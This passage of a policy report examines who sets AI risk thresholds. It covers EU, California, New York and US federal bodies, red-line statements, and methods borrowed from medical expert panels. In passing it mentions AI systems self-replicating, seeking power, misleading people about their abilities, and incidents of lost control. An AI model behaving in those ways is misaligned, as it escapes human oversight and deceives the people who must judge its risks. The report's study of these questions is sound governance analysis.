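Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their two-year terms. They must also declare any relevant jobs, consulting, advisory roles and research funding from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Past ties do not disqualify anyone. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, used to work at OpenAI.

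The rule is less clear about people whose organizations work with AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, one of the evaluators that OpenAI gave closer access in November 2026. The Commission's call refers to contracts between a provider and the candidate but does not specify how the rule applies to contracts with the candidate's organization. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove some of the people who know the latest models best.

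The panel advises on which models pose systemic risk, but legislators had already written the main threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, into the Act. The panel matters most for models below that line, because if it suspects that one is dangerous, it can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission then decides whether to designate the model as posing systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, though the AI Office can refuse the request.

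Random variation in who is selected affects a panel of 60 much less than a panel of nine. If 60 percent of experts favored an alert, a randomly chosen panel of 60 would have a majority for it more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a panel of nine. However, the Commission did not choose the members at random, and a larger panel does not correct for a leaning that its members share.

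The few members who draft an opinion may also have more influence on it than the full panel of 60. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Commission's research service, decides who works on each task, in consultation with the chair. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models and on AI that improves itself. The secretariat's choice of drafters on such subjects could matter more than the balance of the whole panel.

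### California and New York

California's main group of experts came from three institutions. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for advice on a better approach. The Governor of California (2025) said he wanted "workable guardrails" based on science.

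*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists 23 authors: 14 from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. Another 24 people reviewed the draft, ten of them at Berkeley and eight at law schools. None of the 47 is listed as affiliated with an AI company.

These lists omit financial interests. Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up, and Ion Stoica, one of the reviewers, had co-founded Databricks, which has trained its own language models. These ties do not show that either of them favored the industry. Members of the EU panel have to disclose interests of this kind.

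The California experts advised legislators to decide what a policy was for, then choose a threshold that suited that purpose and was easy to revise. They did not propose a threshold for dangerous AI or take a position on any particular bill.

Legislators set the numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures.

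The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the line at 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's before she signed it in December. New York's final, stricter figure therefore came from political bargaining and a wish for consistent rules, not from a new panel of experts.

Legislators did not explain the value judgment behind these figures. If 50 deaths or serious injuries count as much as $1 billion in damage, each is valued at $20 million. New York's original figure of 100 people would have valued each at $10 million. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's damage figure applies to a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds costing $1 million each, the total would be $10 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the $1 billion threshold.

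The harm figures are also incomplete as risk thresholds because they include no maximum probability. SB 53 lets large developers choose their own thresholds, as long as they explain how they use them to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Two companies could agree that a disaster killing 51 people would be catastrophic, but one might accept a 1 percent chance of it and the other only 0.01 percent.

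California's legislators followed the experts' general direction but did not adopt everything they favored. Bommasani and colleagues recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of harmful incidents and evaluation by outsiders. SB 53 covers the first three. It does not require outside evaluation, but large developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

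The compute thresholds are easier to compare, because each uses computing power to select models for closer oversight.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
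| Who chooses the capability thresholds | The companies | The companies | The companies |

A model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore comes under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but not under SB 53. Timing does not fully explain the tenfold difference, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10<sup>26</sup> about two months before EU negotiators agreed on their lower figure. European legislators may have been more cautious or may have wanted to cover more companies. The thresholds also trigger different duties, so the gap does not measure how much risk each group would accept.

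### The federal framework

Much less is known about who sets the tests for the US government. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

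In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check the professions, employers or conflicts of interest of the people who set the tests, or compare their thresholds with anyone else's. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that the government was willing to intervene, but not which capability or probability of harm would lead it to do so again.

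### Red lines and the people who sign them

Scientists and public figures have also proposed limits without being appointed by governments. A nonprofit and its partners invite prominent researchers, mainly from China and Western countries, to the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a statement with five red lines. Under these, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, unduly seek power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or be able to consistently mislead people about any of these abilities.

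The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which three nonprofit and academic organizations launched at the United Nations in September 2025, had a much wider range of supporters. More than 200 prominent people signed at the start, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, along with more than 70 organizations. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but did not settle what the lines should be. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December 2026.

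These signatures are weak evidence of what experts in general think, because people who disagree with a statement do not sign it and nobody publishes a list of those who declined. If 10,000 people were qualified to judge and 200 signed, support among the whole group could be anywhere from 2 percent to nearly 100 percent. The organizers of the Beijing statement also narrowed the pool by choosing whom to invite. A survey that reports how many people disagreed, such as the one by Schuett and colleagues, is more informative even when many invitees do not respond.

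The statements are better evidence that agreement is possible. Leading Chinese and Western researchers signed the Beijing statement, so rivalry between their countries does not prevent scientists from accepting the same wording. Agreeing on when an AI has crossed a line is harder. Astra, which OpenAI classed as Critical for cybersecurity in 2026, may well have crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, but the signatories created no body to decide whether it had.

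Raman and colleagues came closer to usable thresholds in their recommendations on intolerable risk. All five worked at one Berkeley research center, and the outsiders they consulted did not necessarily endorse the result. The five described their proposals as thresholds and avoided explicitly drawing red lines. Their wording on two dangers is similar enough to the Beijing statement's that the two can be compared.

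| Danger | Beijing red line | Berkeley threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | AI substantially increases someone's ability to design them | AI is substantially more useful than existing sources for information, planning or carrying out an attack |
| Cyberattacks | AI can carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own | AI can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, and changes attackers' methods faster than defenses develop |

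A model that can help a skilled person invent a new kind of cyberattack, but cannot carry out the attack itself, could meet the first part of the Berkeley threshold without crossing the Beijing line. This difference does not show that the Berkeley group was more worried, because Raman and colleagues wanted thresholds to come well before disaster. In their example, if an AI that can copy itself is a red line, the threshold should be several levels lower. Crossing some of their thresholds would also lead to stronger safeguards instead of an immediate halt.

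However, they did not want to treat every measurable increase in danger as intolerable, because that would give companies a reason to avoid sensitive tests. They also suggested that a firm line may make sense earlier for biological and similar weapons than for cyberattacks, because software is usually quicker and cheaper to fix than physical defenses are to build. Neither group defined "substantially", so two panels could apply the same sentence and still disagree about a model.

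### International panels that cannot set thresholds

The International AI Safety Report is the best-known attempt to summarize the evidence on AI risk for governments. The British government commissioned it after a 2023 summit and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. About 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominate an advisory panel, but the chair and the writers control the content. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. The report assesses evidence and does not recommend policies, so its writers have no mandate to set a threshold.

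The same is true of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appoints its 40 members from a list that the Secretary-General recommends. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, which would prevent the concentration of authors seen in California. The panel's annual reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

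The IPCC works under similar limits, but its authors still decide where "moderate" climate risk ends and "high" risk begins. An AI panel could similarly classify capabilities by how dangerous they are, and governments could then attach duties to each category. The panel members' judgments would affect the threshold even though governments had formally set it.

Expert reports already influence other bodies through their definitions. Bommasani and colleagues took their definition of artificial general intelligence from the International AI Safety Report, and Raman and colleagues drew on the report when they chose which risks to cover. Risks left out of such a report may get less attention from everyone who relies on it.

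### The same experts on several bodies

Many of these groups share members. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and one of the working groups for the EU Code. He also sits on the EU's scientific panel, reviewed the California report, and signed the Beijing statement and the Global Call. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds, was a vice-chair for the Code, reviewed the California report and joined the EU panel. In all, four of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs are now on the EU panel, and two others helped write the California report.

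Governments have good reasons to choose the same people. Few researchers know both the technology and the policy, and someone who helped write a rule can explain what it was meant to do. But the overlap makes agreement between the groups less informative, as it did for the panels on fine-particle pollution.

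## Rules for choosing and combining experts

A government that wanted to depend less on a few familiar experts could borrow rules from medicine and engineering. Researchers have tested some of these rules, while others are mainly recommendations.

| Rule | What an AI threshold-setting body would have to do | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on conflicts of interest | Publish members' ties to AI companies and keep people with ties in the minority and out of the chair | Only by comparing organizations with more and fewer rules |
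| Mixed membership | Reserve seats for several professions and for people the risks affect | Yes, in medicine |
| Open call and lots | Publish the criteria and draw at random among equally qualified applicants | Organizers have used it but not compared it with other methods |
| Two panels | Give both the same evidence and question, and publish both answers | Yes, in medicine |
| Weighting by accuracy | First ask members questions that have known answers | Yes, for estimates of facts |
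| Public limits on risk | Ask the public how much risk is acceptable and experts how likely harm is | An Australian survey comes close |
| Published disagreement | Name the members and release their ratings, the spread and any dissent | Apparently not for its effect on verdicts |

### Limits on conflicts of interest

In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine advised that people with conflicts of interest should make up only a minority of a guideline panel and not chair it. Many medical organizations have such rules but do not reliably follow them. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, surveyed organizations whose guidelines appeared in a US database in 2012. Of the 60 that described their rules, 41 required most panel members to be free of conflicts and 39 required the chair to be. But 25 of the 41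 (61 percent) had produced at least one guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to drug or device companies.

Some of these cases may not have been breaches. The survey began in December 2013, so an organization could have adopted its rule after publishing the guideline. An organization might also not have counted a tie to a company as a conflict if the company sold nothing relevant. But only 15 of the 60 organizations had a procedure for dealing with violations.

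The survey covered 18 rules. For each additional rule an organization reported, its guidelines contained about 9 percent fewer recommendations in favor of patented products and 32 percent more against them. The study doesn't show that adopting a rule changes a panel's advice, because organizations choose their own rules, and one that is wary of industry may both adopt more rules and recommend fewer new drugs.

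An AI body would have to decide whether research grants and free computing count as financial ties, as salaries and shares do, and someone would need to check each panel for ties before it met. The body's own funding matters too, because it could exclude company employees from its panels while depending on company money itself. Campsall and colleagues found that 60 of 95 medical organizations took money from drug or device companies, but only four of 290 guidelines disclosed such ties.

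Strict limits on conflicts of interest can reduce a panel's expertise. On the US drug committees, average expertise fell sharply after Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts. As a compromise, developers' staff could explain what their models can do, then leave before the panel discusses the threshold and votes. Of the 60 medical organizations, 36 kept members with conflicts from discussing, drafting or voting on related recommendations.

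### Open calls, lots and second panels

A German project on the quality of bowel cancer care advertised for panel members online and through medical societies, and 77 people applied for about a dozen places (Ludt, Urban and colleagues, 2013, *Evaluating the Quality of Colorectal Cancer Care*). The organizers chose members from the most relevant disciplines and drew lots when candidates were equally qualified. All members declared their conflicts of interest in writing, and two patient representatives had the same votes as everyone else.

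Drawing lots makes it harder for an official to pack a panel with people who share a rare opinion. But whoever writes the eligibility criteria can make them so narrow that only one candidate qualifies. An open call draws only people who want to serve. No radiation oncologist applied to the German panel, so the organizers had a medical society nominate one as an adviser. Ludt and colleagues show that a lottery is practical, but they did not compare the panel's verdicts with those of a panel chosen another way.

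Chance still affects a panel's verdict when organizers draw members at random, as the disagreements between the US hysterectomy panels show. Running two panels reveals some of this variation, but two panels will often reach the same verdict even when the profession is closely divided, so their agreement can be falsely reassuring. An AI body should also decide in advance what to do if its panels disagree, such as adopting the stricter threshold, so that officials can't pick whichever answer they prefer.

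Organizers can also reserve seats for people likely to disagree. In *The impact of patient preferences and costs*, the organizers of the back pain panel knew that clinicians who perform a procedure give it higher ratings, so they appointed three clinicians who used spinal manipulation, three who did not, and three researchers. An AI body could divide its seats among people who build or test models, people who defend the likely targets of an attack, and independent researchers. Mixed medical groups have tended to make more conservative recommendations than single-discipline groups, so a mixed AI panel could set a stricter threshold.

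A panel's ratings can also shift when a member is absent. When the back pain panel met again in 2017, a member who consistently gave high ratings could not come. The average median rating fell by about 0.2 points, entirely because of this absence. The effect on verdicts was small, with only about three more "inappropriate" verdicts on each of two lists of 450 scenarios. An AI body could guard against this by naming a substitute from the same profession for each member.

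### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Most panels give every member an equal say, but some members may be much better than others at estimating. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure this skill. Experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. The organizers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For example, *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) reports that security experts were asked how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the past year.

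For each question, experts typically give a low value, a middle value and a high value. They should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50 percent chance that it is below the middle one and a 95 percent chance that it is below the high one. These values create four bands, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Let *p* be the expected share for a band and *s* the share of *N* questions for which the truth actually fell there. The method adds up this quantity over the four bands:

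2*N* × *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

An expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get results at least as far from the expected pattern. If one of ten true values falls outside the expert's ranges and the other nine split four and five around the expert's middle values, the score is about 0.68. If six fall outside, three on each side, and the other four split evenly, the score is about 0.002.

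An expert could avoid missing the true value by giving very wide ranges, so the method multiplies the accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. The product sets the weight of the expert's answers on the questions the panel cares about.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyzed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three quarters of the experts were inaccurate by the usual statistical test. Bad luck could not explain the differences between them, since randomly shuffling answers within each panel produced panels that varied much less than the real ones.

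The researchers calculated the weights from about 80 percent of the questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted answers scored higher than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. However, the researchers measured success with the method's own score. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes earlier tests for this and for reusing the questions that had set the weights. Testing on separate questions solves only the second problem. The higher scores came from narrower ranges, since the weighted answers were slightly less accurate statistically (0.43 versus 0.54 for equal weighting).

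Combining experts' full ranges, even with equal weights, seems to provide most of the benefit. Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of experts' middle values had errors 65 percent larger than the weighted answers did, and 46 percent larger than combining their full ranges with equal weights did. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' middle values averaged 533, but combining their ranges gave an answer close to 200, with or without weights. An AI panel could therefore get much of the improvement by asking experts for ranges and combining them, without any calibration questions.

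Weighting can also make a panel depend more on one person. One study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, and the researchers calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Seven of the experts could each get all the weight or none, depending on the set. Whoever chose the questions could therefore have determined whose opinion counted.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests Cooke's method as one way to gather expert estimates of cyber risk. The results of new trials like the one on virus reconstruction could provide calibration questions. However, how well experts answer such questions may be a poor guide to how well they can judge the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

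A checkable question needs a precise answer. Jackson and colleagues criticize company thresholds for using undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". The AI developer Magic has a more precise cyber threshold, which includes cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws at least tenfold. A panel could score an expert's estimate of that reduction because the estimate could turn out to be wrong.

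Checking experts only against one another is a weaker test because it cannot reveal that the whole group is wrong. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares individual estimates with the group's consensus. This comparison can identify odd answers, such as those of one expert who gave the same estimate for every task, however hard it was.

No calibration question can test whether a 1 percent risk is acceptable, because no later event will reveal the right answer. Jackson and colleagues call deciding what is intolerable "a societal, not statistical, challenge". A body that uses the method should therefore apply the weights only to probabilities and other factual estimates.

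### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Experts could take the public's values into account if somebody told them what those values were. When the back and neck pain panels met again, the organizers tried something similar by presenting a large survey in which 84 percent of chiropractic patients said avoiding surgery was very or extremely important to their choice of treatment. They also showed that spinal manipulation cost about as much as the alternatives.

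Panel members changed few of their ratings in response to this information. The back pain panel changed 11 of 7,200, and the number of scenarios in each category stayed the same. The neck pain panel changed 162 of 8,184, all because of patients' preferences, and only a few verdicts changed. Two of its members made almost three quarters of the rating changes, one mostly lowering ratings and the other raising them.

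Yet 15 of the 19 members who attended said that patients' preferences could change their ratings. Several thought an individual patient's wishes mattered more than the average preference. The treatment was also fairly cheap, so its cost gave them little reason to reconsider. In another study, a panel rated an expensive drug for use before orthopedic surgery, and the share of scenarios it called appropriate fell from 66 to 53 percent when members considered limited resources. Experts can evidently take costs into account when they are large, but an AI body should not assume that briefing its members on public opinion will change their judgments.

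Another option is to ask the public directly. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians. Ninety-four percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

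These answers could supply the values needed in the formula for when to act. The ten-year delay lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be at least 22 times as bad as the delay. The 80 percent who support the delay apparently believe a catastrophe would be at least that much worse. Experts could then estimate how much a proposed safeguard would reduce the risk, and officials could weigh that benefit against the safeguard's drawbacks.

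Noetel contrasts what the public expects with experts' estimates of a 2 to 12 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as flying. Noetel seems to get this figure by converting a small chance of an enormous disaster into average deaths per year, since the article compares the risk to five airliners crashing every day. People who consider one huge disaster worse than the same number of deaths spread over decades would need a different comparison.

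The wording of such questions could also shift the threshold. Most respondents wanted aviation-level safety, yet most also supported a delay that would leave a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe. Respondents may not have thought about how ten years without new medicines would harm them. A smaller group of citizens could study the question for longer, but the threshold would then also depend on who was in the group.

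AI companies have little experience consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they have done this and gives at least one company a score of zero.

### Publishing disagreement

Suppose nine experts estimate the chance that a model will enable a major attack. On one panel, all the estimates are between 2 and 5 percent, with a median of 3 percent. On another, they range from 0.1 to 40 percent, with the same median, and four are above 8 percent. A government that would act at 8 percent should be much more worried by the second panel's estimates, but it couldn't tell the two panels apart if both published only the median.

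Some expert groups conceal disagreement by design. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes US National Institutes of Health conferences that kept panels behind closed doors until they agreed on a text. Coulter and colleagues argue that this gives dominant members more influence and often produces only statements that nobody objects to. The RAND/UCLA method measures agreement without requiring it. For AI, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected judgments from more than 270 experts and shows how widely their severity estimates varied.

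An AI body should publish its members' ratings from before and after discussion. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends a Delphi-style process to reduce extreme differences between assessors, and recommends that assessors state their starting probabilities so that they can discuss why they disagree. If the body releases only the final ratings, outsiders cannot tell how far apart members were at the start.

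Publishing names next to ratings would let researchers compare members' judgments with their employers and past funding, as they have done with votes on US drug committees. But members might worry about offending an employer or a government. The body could instead name its members but publish the ratings under code numbers, with each person's profession and type of employer. On a panel of nine, though, readers could easily tell which ratings came from the only virologist. Dissenting members should also be able to publish their reasons.

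### Delay, secrecy and false balance

Careful procedures take time. The German project ran for two years, although the panel's ratings took only about four months. OpenAI took less than four weeks from its first announcement about Astra to declaring the model's safeguards good enough for release. A body could use the slower procedures to set thresholds in advance, then have a smaller standing group judge individual models. The body would need to choose this group just as carefully, because the group would decide what the thresholds meant in practice.

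*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes using language models to produce structured risk estimates, which could be much faster than using a panel of human experts. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and the model's developer may have an interest in where the threshold is set.

Members who judge whether a model could help build a weapon may need to see test results that are too dangerous to publish, and some may need security clearance. These requirements would further shrink the pool of eligible experts, which conflict-of-interest rules have already reduced. The body could still publish most of its numerical ratings, since an attacker usually learns much less from a probability than from the reasons for it.

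Reserving seats for different opinions can also create false balance. If 5 percent of qualified experts think a danger is negligible, giving them three of nine seats would greatly exaggerate their support. But a nine-member panel drawn at random would include none of them about 63 percent of the time, so the panel might never consider their argument. The body could instead invite them to submit evidence and require the panel to answer it in writing. US law requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view, but this does not determine how many seats a rare opinion should get.
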